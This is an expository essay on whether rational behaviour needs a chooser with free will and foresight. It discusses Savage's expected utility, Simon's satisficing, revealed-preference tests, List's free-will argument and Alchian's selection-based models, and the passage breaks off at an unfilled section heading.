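# Does rational behaviour require an agent who chooses freely and foresees the consequences?

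## What the assumption says, and what would count as doing without it

Rational choice theory is a family of models that economists, and many psychologists and philosophers, use to describe how a sensible agent decides what to do. In the usual version, the agent faces several options, knows what each would lead to (or at least how likely each result is), and picks the one whose results it likes best. Economists use these models to predict what shoppers, firms and investors will do, while philosophers more often use them to work out what a person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility theory, the best-known of these models, as a theory of how people ought to choose.

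Much behaviour that looks rational comes from sources that do not obviously fit the description of an agent who chooses freely and foresees the consequences, such as foraging animals, firms that stumbled on a profitable habit, and trained computer programs. These may fit the description after all, or rational behaviour may not require such an agent. To decide which, we need to know what the description assumes and what "rational" means.

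### Two assumptions

The description contains two separate assumptions. The first, autonomy of choice, is that the agent has more than one option and itself chooses between them. The second, foresight of consequences, is that the agent knows the outcome of each option, or at least the probabilities of its possible outcomes.

An agent can have either autonomy or foresight without the other. A gambler facing a row of unmarked slot machines is free to play any of them but has no idea what they pay. A prisoner may know exactly what lies behind each of two doors while the guards push him through one. Evidence that a creature manages without foresight therefore does not by itself show whether it manages without autonomy.

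Philosophers disagree about what it means for an agent's options to be "open". On a demanding reading, the agent could have taken another option even if everything up to that moment had been the same. On a modest reading, the options are all within the agent's power, and which one comes about depends on what goes on inside the agent. A chess program running on fixed code has open options only on the modest reading. The philosopher Christian List has argued that explaining behaviour as rational choice commits us to alternatives that really are open. The claim "this system has no autonomy" is ambiguous until someone picks a reading.

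### The formal picture

The standard formal version goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who illustrated it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972) with the example of a cook making an omelet. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away.

Actions are the things the agent can do, states are the ways the world might be, and outcomes are what the agent ends up with. A function g takes an action and a state and returns an outcome. *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) derives from these what Savage called an act, a rule pairing every state with an outcome. The outcomes in the table below are Savage's, and the numbers in brackets are made-up utilities, which measure how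 much the cook likes each outcome.

| Action | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost (6) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The expected utility of an action a is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability p of each state s:

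EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(g(a, s)), summed over all states s.

If the egg has a 90 per cent chance of being good, the bowl scores 9.0, the saucer 8.8 and the bin 6.2, so the cook should use the bowl. At 80 per cent, the saucer is the best choice, scoring 8.6 to the bowl's 8.0. The bowl and the saucer score the same at 87.5 per cent.

How much the cook has to know depends on the model of choice. Under certainty, the cook knows the state of the egg, reads down one column and takes the largest number. Under known risk, the cook knows only the odds, say from a supplier's records showing that nine eggs in ten are good. Under subjective probability, the cook doesn't need to know even the odds. In *Rationality*, the economists Blume and Easley (2007) contrast a roulette wheel, where the odds are known, with a horse race, where the bettor has to supply her own. Her degrees of belief must fit together as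 probabilities, but they need not be true.

A person can maximise subjective expected utility while holding false beliefs. A cook who is wrongly convinced that every egg is rotten can do it perfectly and still throw away good food all year. The claim that people's probabilities match the real ones is a separate hypothesis, which economists call rational expectations. Blume and Easley regret the name, because people can act in their own interest as they see it without seeing it accurately.

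Savage could even accommodate a cook who does not know what the actions do. Suppose the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage replied that there are then four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Ignorance of consequences becomes uncertainty about the state of the world. But the agent now needs a complete list of the ways the world might be, as Savage acknowledged. Taken to its limit, his "Look before you leap" principle has a person survey every possible policy for the rest of his life and choose one today. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not follow the principle even when planning a picnic or playing chess. They have to reduce their problems to small worlds first, and he could give no general rule for doing so.

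Savage derived probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. To prefer one act to another means, roughly, that the person would decide on it if those two were the only acts available. As Gaifman and Liu (2015) summarise his theorem in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, if the preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities to events, and one utility scale (up to the choice of zero and unit), on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Savage's own proof relies on some strange acts, including one that produces a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu show that for problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences, it is enough to have two acts that each produce the same outcome in every state.

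The agent in this theorem does not have to calculate anything. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational agents "merely act as if they maximize" subjective expected utility, and may not even have the concept. This makes expected utility an as-if explanation, which predicts behaviour by treating a system as if it maximised something, whether or not the system does so internally. An observer can sometimes assign probabilities and utilities to a system that has no foresight, as long as its choices are orderly enough, so being able to assign them is poor evidence of foresight.

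### Simon's list

Herbert Simon took the theory as a description of how real organisms decide, and he thought it a bad one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) he set out what models of rational behaviour generally require, in whole or in part:

1. a set of alternatives;
2. the smaller set of alternatives that the organism actually considers;
3. the possible outcomes;
4. a pay-off function, giving the value the organism places on each outcome;
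5. information about which outcomes may follow each alternative;
6. the probability of each outcome, given each alternative.

The first two items concern autonomy and the last two concern foresight. The fourth concerns neither, because an agent could be free and perfectly informed and still have no settled view of what it wants.

Simon then listed what the classical rules require of the agent. It must put a definite value, or at least a range of values, on every possible outcome, so it must be able to say exactly what the outcomes are, with no "unanticipated consequences". It must rank all the outcomes consistently. Depending on the rule, it must also know either what each alternative will bring or how probable each outcome is. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He did not claim to have disproved it, since he allowed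 that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind.

The classical max-min rule does not need the sixth item. It compares the worst outcome of each action and selects the action whose worst outcome is best. In the omelet case the worst outcomes score 0, 7 and 6, so the cook uses the saucer, whatever the odds. A cook who follows this rule lacks foresight as defined above, because she has no probabilities, but she still knows the worst outcome each action could have.

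Simon's own proposal went further in the same direction. Someone selling a house might fix $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. In general, the agent picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall in that set, and stops when it finds one. In his 1953 draft of the same paper, Simon also let the standard rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. When he tried the method on two middle-game chess positions, he had to examine fewer than a hundred of the roughly 10²⁴ legal variations that a sequence of sixteen moves allows.

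Simon assumed less foresight, but his house seller still has options, chooses among them, and knows what accepting an offer will bring. The economists Armen Alchian and Gary Becker went further, with models in which economic behaviour stays orderly even if firms or consumers foresee nothing.

### Choice functions and tests of consistency

If preferences show up only in choices, one can study the choices directly, without considering the agent's mind. A choice function is a rule that gives the option taken from each menu, or a set of options in versions that allow ties. It describes what is chosen but doesn't explain why. Revealed preference is the method of inferring preferences from these choices and testing whether the choices are consistent. Da Silva and Bonini explain in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that, in consumer theory, a buyer who takes one bundle of goods when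 she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first.

The basic test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Leaving ties aside, it requires that an agent who takes x from a menu that includes y never takes y from a menu that includes x. *Rationality*, an online text on behavioural economics, gives a restaurant example in which a diner breaks a closely related condition. The diner picks fish over chicken, then switches to chicken when the waiter mentions that there is also a vegetarian dish. Fish and chicken were on both menus, so the diner has broken the weak axiom too.

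According to Schenone (2023), if an agent passes the test on a rich enough collection of menus, then all its choices can be explained by a preference relation that is complete (it ranks every pair of options) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Suppose an agent takes fish over chicken, chicken over pasta, and pasta over fish. No two of these choices directly contradict each other, so the agent passes on these three menus, but no ranking fits. If the agent is also offered all three dishes at once, it violates the weak axiom whichever dish it takes, because it has already turned that dish down for one of the other two.

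Real shopping data rarely include every menu, so economists use a stronger test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which covers whole chains of choices. If a buyer's purchases reveal a preference for A over B, for B over C, and so on down to Z, then A must not have been cheaper than Z when she bought Z. A finite set of purchases passes the test exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods ranks each purchase at least as high as anything else she could have afforded at the time.

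Few people pass perfectly, so it helps to measure how badly they fail. Suppose a buyer has $10 a day. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On each day the other day's basket would have cost her only $8, so each purchase reveals a preference that the other contradicts. The usual index, devised by the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how far one must shrink the budgets, when working out what she could have afforded, to remove the contradictions. Here they must shrink to 80 per cent, so her index is 0.8, where 1 would mean full consistency. Loosely, she behaves like a consistent buyer who wastes up to a fifth of her money.

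Passing the consistency test means little if the test is easy. When an agent chooses from every menu of two or more among three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice, and 6 of them fit some ranking, so someone who picks at random passes one time in four. With four options, the chance falls to one in 864. A pass is also little help in predicting new choices, because, as Blume and Easley point out, an observer can infer nothing from consistency on one collection of menus about what the agent will choose from a menu outside it.

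A sensible choice can also fail the test. Blume and Easley describe a hungry but well-mannered dinner guest who always takes the second-largest piece on the plate. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, he takes the medium one. If the large piece has already gone, he takes the small one, and so breaks the weak axiom. Some theorists reply that the consistency conditions were meant only for changes of menu that give the agent no new information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* fairly questions this reply, because it is hard to say which changes those are without relying on conditions of the kind in dispute.

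### Three standards of rational behaviour

To call behaviour rational is to say that it meets some standard, and researchers use at least three. The first is sound deliberation, which means that the agent arrived at its action by reasoning well from what it believes and wants. The second is consistency, in the sense just described. The third is success, which means that the behaviour achieves a goal or, in biology, raises fitness. The zoologist Alex Kacelnik made much the same distinctions in his 2006 essay "Meanings of Rationality", assigning the first notion to philosophers and psychologists, the second to economists and the third to biologists.

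An agent can succeed without deliberating. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how computer scientists use the word "rationality", separates rational reasoning from rational behaviour. An agent behaves rationally if it acts so as to get the best outcome, or the best expected outcome. Correct inference is one way to do that, and there may be others.

Consistency also doesn't reliably go with success. A worker who always takes the lower-paid of two otherwise identical jobs is consistent but earns less than he could. The dinner guest is inconsistent but gets what he wants, as much food as manners allow. Biologists have made the same point about animals. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio with showing that the rationality axioms of economics are neither necessary nor sufficient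 for biologically adaptive behaviour.

According to Blume and Easley, economists officially define rationality as only consistency of choice, but in practice they explain markets by what people believe and want. These explanations assume an agent who deliberates, which the official definition does not require. An argument that starts with one notion of rationality and ends with the other can seem to prove far more than it does.

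It also matters whether the behaviour in question is an individual's or a group's. Blume and Easley hold that economists build decision models to explain aggregates of people, not single individuals. A market may respond to a price rise as a rational buyer would, even if no buyer in it is rational. That finding would be about markets and would leave open whether any individual can behave rationally without choice and foresight.

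### The two claims

Two claims are now in view, and they need different evidence.

The sufficiency claim is that agents who choose freely and know the consequences behave rationally. As it stands, this is false, because the agent also needs consistent preferences. Someone who prefers fish to chicken, chicken to pasta and pasta to fish can be as free and well informed as anyone and still have no best dish to order.

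She also has to be able to work out which option is best. A driver with a full distance table can find the length of any route by adding up the distances. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips through twenty towns, and she can know how to calculate the length of each without knowing which is shortest. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list "calculative rationality" among the aims of AI research, a property of agents that would eventually find the best action, perhaps too late for it to be useful.

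She must also carry out her choice. Blume and Easley recall the economist Thomas Schelling's account of how part of him wanted nicotine and part of him wanted to give it up. Such a smoker may know the risks and have every opportunity to stop, but smoke anyway.

With these conditions added, the sufficiency claim is much safer, partly because it is now close to a definition. An agent that has consistent preferences, identifies the option that serves them best and takes it already fits most of what economists mean by "rational". But rational behaviour may not require all of this. Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* that people often cannot rank their options and are not irrational for that. They can protect their interests by sticking with the status quo or taking the safest course. If he is right, complete preferences can lead to sensible behaviour but are not necessary for it.

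The necessity claim says that rational behaviour occurs only where there is an agent with both autonomy and foresight. One counterexample would refute it, but a good one is harder to find than it may seem. Suppose a water tank has several outlets at different heights. The water always settles at the lowest open outlet. If we treat the open outlets as the menu and the final water level as the choice, the tank passes every consistency test. Yet it has no foresight, and nobody would say that it chooses. If rational behaviour requires only consistency, the tank is enough to refute the necessity claim.

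Most people will want to say, reasonably, that the tank does not behave at all, but they then need to explain what it lacks without answering "a chooser with foresight", which would settle the question by definition. The same problem arises if "rational" means soundly deliberated. Deliberating means weighing options by their expected consequences, so the necessity claim becomes close to a truism that no experiment could overturn. The claim is open to evidence if "rational" means consistent or successful. Success is harder to achieve trivially than consistency, at least if the system has to reach its goal in varied circumstances and more often than luck would allow.

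Anyone offering a counterexample must also specify whether autonomy or foresight is absent, and show that it really is. A case without foresight refutes the claim that both are required, but autonomy might still be indispensable. The evidence has to concern how the system produces its behaviour: how someone built it, what information reaches it, and what happens when its surroundings change. It is not enough that an observer can describe the system as maximising something, because nearly any orderly enough system can be described that way. If some foresight remains, as with Simon's house seller or the cook who looks only at worst cases, the example shows that rational behaviour is possible with less foresight, which is a weaker result than showing that it is possible with none.

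The foresight behind a system's good behaviour can also belong to someone else. A vending machine gives correct change because an engineer worked out in advance what it should do with each coin. The machine is a counterexample to the claim that a thing must look ahead to behave well, but not to the claim that someone must look ahead. A counterexample to the second claim would be a case in which good behaviour arose without any planner, for instance through selection, where some behaviours persist or spread because of their results, whatever produced them.

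## The argument that rational choice presupposes a free chooser

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that under the theory of rational choice, calling behaviour rational implies that something chose it. If this is right, it would be futile to look for rational behaviour without a chooser. List concludes that we should believe in free choice much as we believe in gravity.

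His argument concerns autonomy and has little to do with foresight. He requires an agent to consider its options, but he allows this to be "fast and instinctive", so an agent could meet his conditions without knowing much about the consequences of its options. At most, his argument could establish that rational behaviour requires free choice, which is half of the necessity claim.

List holds that free will requires three things. The agent must be an intentional agent, one that pursues goals in a way others can make sense of. It must have alternative courses of action, and its intentions must cause its actions. A woman who picks tea over coffee has free will in this sense if she wanted a drink, could have had either, and took the tea because she intended to. She need not have chosen her tastes. List considers it unrealistically demanding to require that freedom extend to the whole history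 of a person's preferences.

Many philosophers require less for free will than List does. Some compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if the past fixes everything we do, count a person as free when her intentions support her action, whether or not she could ever have acted differently. List rejects this weaker notion and requires real alternatives at every choice. In this paper he argues only for agency and alternatives, and leaves causal control to his other work, so the paper's title is slightly broader than its argument.

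### Open branches

Game theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. Each fork is a point where the agent must choose, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete way things could go. Three left-or-right choices give eight paths, of which four remain after the first choice and two after the second. In List's formal version, something is possible at a fork if it happens on at least one path through that fork, and necessary if it happens on all of them.

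The theorist then picks out a path, say left, right, left, as the rational one. Turning right at the first fork would be irrational, but the agent could do it. List thinks decision theory requires this difference between what is rational and what is possible. If only one path were possible, it would count as rational by default, and the theorist would have nothing to select.

The gap matters most when the theory serves as advice. Suppose Savage's cook thinks the sixth egg has an 80 per cent chance of being good, and so ought to break it into the saucer, but she can only break it into the bowl. The advice then violates the principle that a person ought to do something only if she can do it ("ought implies can"). If she can only use the saucer, the advice is trivial. A theorist could avoid this problem by redefining the theory's aim as discovering which of several apparent options is the only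 real possibility. List replies, correctly, that decision theorists don't take themselves to be doing this.

On the modest reading of open options, the cook can use the saucer if doing so is within her power, even if her brain chemistry guarantees that she will decide on the bowl. Advice can still be useful to her, because hearing it may change her decision. A determinist can therefore accept that "ought implies can" by reading "can" in this modest sense. List wants a stronger sense, but the normative argument does not show that decision theory needs one.

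### Apple, banana, coconut

List's other argument is about description. Economists who want to explain behaviour start from a choice function, the record of what a person takes from each menu. In his example, a person offered an apple, a banana and a coconut takes the apple. Offered two fruits, she takes the apple over the banana and the banana over the coconut. A simple hypothesis explains these choices by saying that whenever she can choose between several options, she chooses the one she most prefers.

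Suppose now that only one fruit was possible on each occasion. The first entry in the record must then mean something like "when she falsely thinks that all three fruits are possible, only the apple is possible, and she takes it". The hypothesis becomes that, whenever she falsely appears to have a choice, she can do only what she most prefers. List doubts that this explains anything. A good explanation should make the facts less surprising without inventing errors to do so, and this one requires a false belief on every occasion.

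The reinterpretation would create a problem for economists who use revealed preference. This method relies on menus that anyone can observe. For example, an experimenter puts out some fruit and records which piece a person takes. If the menu instead consists of whatever the person wrongly believes she could take, the experimenter has to know her beliefs before he can infer anything from her choices.

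Attributing the false belief to the observer instead also has odd results. Decision theorists sometimes study people who overlook some of their options, such as a diner who knows of two dishes when the kitchen offers three. Normally the theorist has a more accurate view of the options than the diner. But if only one dish was ever possible, the theorist believes in two impossible options and the diner in only one, so the diner's view is more accurate.

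List also considers whether "available" could mean that somebody in the same situation would take the option. On this definition, if Alice takes an apple and Bob takes a banana in the same situation, both fruits are available to both of them. He objects that this is circular, because to know that Alice and Bob are in the same situation, we must already know that they have the same options. We could imagine a duplicate of the world with Bob in Alice's place, but nobody can observe such a world, and the idea may not be coherent when the decision is whether Alice should marry Bob.

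The circularity seems avoidable, at least for fruit. Without mentioning what is possible, an experimenter can say that the same fruit lies unguarded on the same table, within reach of someone whose arms work. A fruit is on the menu if the person would get it by reaching for it. This definition makes the menu public and lets the choice function keep its normal use, but it doesn't imply anything about whether the past had already settled which fruit Alice would reach for. List offers only real forks or false appearances, and this definition involves neither. A determinist does not have to treat menus as lists of illusions, though List is right that a choice function would be a strange object if they were.

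### From indispensable to real

Even if decision theory needs open options, they might be a useful fiction. Economists who say that people behave as if they maximise utility could treat choice the same way. On this reading, the decision tree helps us predict what Alice will do, and we need not believe that she could have done anything else.

List replies that scientists do not treat other indispensable assumptions this way. We do not observe gravity directly, but we believe in it because our best explanation of why things fall requires it. Physicists believe in the Higgs boson because it best explains the decay patterns in particle accelerator data. If the best explanations of human behaviour require agents with alternatives, then to be consistent we must believe in those too. One could refuse to believe in anything unobservable, including gravity, but List thinks it unprincipled to accept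 gravity, organisms and economies while rejecting free will.

The argument has four premises. First, we can explain and predict human behaviour reasonably well. Second, we can do so only by understanding people as agents who make choices. Third, that understanding depends on assuming that they have free will. Fourth, if good explanations require an assumption, we have provisional reason to think it true. List stresses "provisional" because we might find better explanations.

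The last premise is weaker than the examples from physics suggest, because some assumptions are false even though they are hard to do without. Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, compares the theory of rational choice to the physics of frictionless motion, an idealisation that is true of no real surface and that researchers correct by adding theories of error. List allows that good theories simplify, and he could reply that ice comes close to having no friction, but it is harder to say what it would mean to come close to having an alternative.

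Physical determinism raises a more familiar problem. If the past and the laws of nature fix the movement of every molecule in Alice, they also fix that she takes the apple. List replies that physics is the wrong level to look for choice. Physicists have no terms for universities or economies, but both exist. In earlier work he made the reply more precise by defining an agential state as the condition of an agent and her surroundings as a theory of human action would describe it. Many arrangements of molecules correspond to the same agential state. If some of them lead to the apple and others to the banana, both choices are possible given the agential state, even though only one is possible given the actual arrangement of molecules.

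*Once more* (2019), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, complains that it is unclear what List means by an agential state. Even with a clearer definition, Alice's molecules would be in just one of those arrangements, the one that leads to the apple. Any description that omits detail also leaves something open. "A coin leaves the thumb, spinning" is compatible with both heads and tails, but the coin does not choose. To distinguish Alice from the coin, List has to rely on his claim that we can make sense of people, unlike coins, only through their goals and beliefs.

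### Predicting one's own choice

The economist Itzhak Gilboa agrees with List that rational decision requires the idea of free will, but in *Free Will* (2008) he calls that idea a rational illusion. As List quotes him, Gilboa argues that rationality requires us to consider worlds that differ in what we choose, and also to notice obvious regularities, including those in our own behaviour. A person deciding whether to jump out of a window has to consider the world in which she jumps, but she also knows that she will not jump. Gilboa concludes that she has to treat as possible a world she knows to be impossible, and that she can do this only by suspending some of what she knows about herself.

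Gilboa does not think that free will, real or illusory, makes people unpredictable. In a later book chapter (*Free Will and Determinism*, 2013), he remarks that a $100 bill will not lie on the sidewalk for five days, whether or not the passers-by have free will.

List answers with an example from his own life. He doesn't drink alcohol, and anyone who knows him can predict that he won't order it in a bar. He could still order it, though that would go against his preferences and prove the prediction wrong. He contrasts this with predicting an eclipse. An astronomer works out what must happen under the laws of nature, whereas List's friends work out which of several open options he has most reason to take. He makes the same reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who identifies freedom with a strong kind of physical unpredictability. List points out that solar flares are hard to predict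 even though the sun has no free will.

This shows that a predictable choice can be free. Part of Gilboa's puzzle remains, though, because "possible" can also mean "not ruled out by what I know". In that sense, jumping is not possible for someone who knows she won't jump, yet she has to think about it in order to reject it. The difficulty is about what a person may assume while she deliberates, and she would face it even if her will were free.

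Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn propose a drastic solution, that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options in her own decision problem. Levi defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Spohn calls his version the "no probabilities for acts" principle and argues for it mainly on the grounds that such probabilities are unnecessary. When the cook decides whether to break the egg into the bowl or the saucer, she uses the probability that the egg is rotten. Believing that she was 70 per cent likely to use the bowl would not change either option's expected utility, so she doesn't need that probability to decide.

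Levi and Spohn also argue from betting. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) explains their argument before examining it critically. Many theorists measure a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she will bet. Suppose a woman is deciding between tea and coffee, and a friend offers her a bet that costs $9 and pays $10 if she has tea. Taking such a bet would normally show that she is at least 90 per cent confident of winning. But she can take the bet, drink the tea and gain a dollar. Her decision depends on whether a dollar makes up for missing the coffee, so it doesn't show how likely she thought she was to have tea before the offer.

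Spohn applies the thesis only to the choice an agent now faces. The woman can assign a probability to having tea next Tuesday, because in doing so she also predicts the situation she will then be in. Once she has worked out that tea is best now, she can also predict that she will have it, but this prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it.

Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he rebuts the arguments from betting and from decision theory, among others. Vavova reports in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek calls the view "theoretically bankrupt". The betting argument looks weak. A thermometer that heats the water measures its temperature poorly, but the water still has a temperature. Similarly, a bet that gives the woman a reason to drink tea may be a poor measure of a belief she still has. Her friends can estimate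 how likely she is to have tea, and she has at least as much evidence as they do. Spohn says that her estimate plays no part in the decision. This is a reason to leave it out of the decision model, but not obviously a reason to think she cannot have one.

Spohn builds an account of freedom on his principle. In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram an agent uses to decide has no arrows leading into the action she is considering, while an observer's diagram has arrows leading into it from the agent's beliefs and desires. Her action is therefore uncaused from her standpoint but caused from the observer's, and Spohn insists that neither standpoint is primary. He is willing to grant that physics determines everything. But psychologists who study how people fall short of rationality need to know what rationality requires, and he thinks they can find out only by taking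 up the agent's standpoint themselves.

If Spohn is right, anyone who deliberates must treat her options as open. This supports the necessity claim for sound deliberation, where the claim was already close to a truism. The argument does not extend to consistent or successful behaviour in a creature that never deliberates, because such a creature lacks the deliberator's standpoint that Spohn describes.

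### Agents that are not people

List's examples are all human, but the agents in economic models may not be. The philosopher Don Ross argued in *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005) that economists should not equate an economic agent with a whole person. He suggested that an insect is a better example of an economic agent than an adult human, because the insect's goals stay fixed while a person's preferences change over a lifetime. Firms can also be economic agents.

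List could respond to Ross by saying that insects have real alternatives. His paper does not rule this out, since he accepts instinctive processing and notes that biologists sometimes explain animal behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs. Or he could say that an economist who models an insect is using the theory in a non-standard way, but then the theory works without a free chooser in at least some of its applications.

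In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Economists in this field tend to treat one of these choices as a mistake and try to recover the preference she would have had without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside her, whose wishes a faulty outer psychology distorts. Nobody has offered a psychological account of how this inner agent would form consistent preferences. Someone with flawless attention and self-control might still want cake more when it is right in front of her, and this would not be an error of reasoning.

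This undermines the inference from a rational chooser in the model to a rational chooser inside the person. It is a weaker objection to List's argument, which requires people to have options but doesn't require their preferences to be consistent. The cafeteria customer could have chosen the cake or the fruit on either day. Still, it gives us reason to be cautious about arguments from indispensability, since economists found the inner agent hard to do without, and that was not good evidence that people have one.

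### Does the behaviour need a chooser, or only the theory?

The best argument that rational behaviour requires a chooser is that when we call an act rational, we are comparing it with something worse the agent could have done. If the agent had no alternatives, we would only be approving of its movements. In *Rationality and the illusion of choice*, Evans (2014) says that philosophers and psychologists call people irrational in a special sense that does not apply to other animals, which would make sense if the criticism presupposed a choice.

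Anyone who proposes a counterexample then faces a dilemma. If we can explain a system's behaviour only by crediting it with goals and options, then by List's reasoning about gravity it really has options. If we can explain the behaviour without them, the system is like the moon or the weather, which List says "make no choices", and its behaviour is not rational.

List's argument makes a stronger case for a narrower conclusion about human rationality. Its premises concern how we explain human behaviour and how decision theorists usually interpret their models. Even if human rationality involves open options, other rational behaviour might not, just as the best explanation of how birds fly does not show that flight requires feathers. The second half of the dilemma holds by definition, because it assumes that a system is not rational if we can explain its success mechanically. Someone who uses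 "rational" to mean consistent or successful already counts such systems as rational, and List gives them no reason to change how they use the word.

A thermostat has a modest kind of success, keeping a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and opened windows, but on List's principles it has no options. This is because we can explain its behaviour completely by a metal strip that bends as it cools, without saying that the thermostat has two options, heating on and heating off, and takes whichever brings the room closer to 20 degrees.

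Plants are less clear. A shoot bends towards a window because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there lengthen, so it needs options no more than the thermostat does. But suppose that a plant with roots in two pots puts more growth into whichever pot is richer, and keeps adjusting as a gardener changes the supply. Biologists might at first predict its growth best by treating the pots as options, then no longer need to once they learn how each root tip responds to the nutrients around it. List would presumably say that the plant never had options and that the biologists had been wrong, which is fair, since he calls all such conclusions provisional. But it means that we cannot settle whether a system has options until we know how best to explain what it does, so we cannot use his argument to rule out in advance that a system without options behaves rationally.

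The same goes for the behaviour of consumers and firms, List's own subject. He says we would not know where to begin explaining consumers' choices without treating them as intentional agents. We may need to treat a single shopper that way, but we would not need to do so to explain a market that responded to prices in the same way when shoppers bought at random.

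## Economic models without foresight: selected firms and random consumers

Economists usually explain market outcomes by assuming that people choose sensibly. If wages rise, for example, employers notice that labour costs more and buy machines instead. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) showed that some standard predictions about firms hold without this assumption. Gary Becker's *Conducta irracional y teoría económica* (the Spanish translation of his 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory") showed the same for consumers. Both papers are mainly about foresight. Their firms and consumers have several options, but the results don't depend on whether anyone freely chooses among them.

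### Why "maximise profit" gives no guidance

Alchian argued, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot use the textbook rule of maximising profit as a guide to action. Each action then has a range of possible profits, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose one product has even odds of earning $50,000 or $150,000, and another has even odds of losing $100,000 or earning $400,000. The second has the higher average profit, $150,000 against $100,000, but it could easily turn out worse. Alchian thought it nonsense to ask which of the two is the maximum. The firm can ask which range it prefers, but it can't answer that by trying to maximise profit.

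One of the two products will earn more, so one choice will turn out to have maximized earnings, but the firm can't use that fact to choose beforehand. Alchian noted that economists were still looking for a good criterion for choosing between ranges of possible outcomes. Four years later Savage offered expected utility, but a manager who uses it ranks the products by her own beliefs and still can't know in advance which will earn more.

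### Survival by realised profit

Alchian therefore started from results instead of intentions. Firms that take in more than they spend stay in business, and firms that keep making losses close, whatever their managers intended. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the maximum possible profit, and it earns that profit by doing better than its actual competitors, even if every firm falls short of what it could do.

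To isolate this process, he first removed all foresight and motivation. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, though none of the travellers knows why. Those still moving were lucky rather than wise. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can start again, and the traffic shifts even though nobody has changed route.

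The traffic as a whole keeps to the road with petrol, whichever road that is, but an individual traveller stops if the petrol is moved to another road. If rational behaviour means reliable success, the example shows that a population can behave rationally even when none of its members does.

Alchian's more practical example concerns wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every firm in an industry sells $1,000 of goods a day. Half of them use ten workers and $300 of machinery, and half use four workers and $650 of machinery. At a daily wage of $50, the first kind makes a profit of $200 a day and the second $150. If the wage rises to $80, the first kind loses $100 a day and the second still makes $30. The labour-heavy firms close, and average employment per firm falls from seven workers to four. Every manager might truthfully answer an economist's questionnaire by saying that wages never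 affect how many people he hires, but the industry has still replaced labour with capital, as the textbook predicts. Alchian concluded that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary".

The claim is about what it takes for an industry to adjust. In the wage example, no firm behaves better after the change, but the industry does better because some firms have gone.

### Borel's coin-tossers

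Alchian argued that a firm's survival for a century need not be evidence of good judgement, and illustrated this with a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. The first toss puts one player in each pair ahead, and the pair stops when the other draws level. According to Alchian, a hundred-odd pairs would on average still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

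Alchian's figures are somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude. The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is approximately √(2/(πn)). Ten years of eight-hour days contain about 1.05 × 10⁸ tosses, after which about 78 of the million pairs remain. A thousand years contain a hundred times as many tosses, and because the chance falls with the square root of n, a tenth as many pairs remain, about 8.

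The game can produce what looks like learning. By the same formula, a pair that has lasted one year has a 71 per cent chance of lasting a second, while a pair that has lasted ten years has a 95 per cent chance of lasting an eleventh. The older pairs are more likely to last because they have drifted further from a tie, not because they have picked up any skill.

Borel's game shows that pure luck can produce long survival, but it does not show that luck explains why actual firms survive. The result depends heavily on how much trading time each toss represents. If a toss represents a year instead of a second, about 8 per cent of pairs survive a century. Alchian accordingly said that we can infer nothing from a firm's age until we know how many firms started out, and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were.

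### Imitation and trial and error

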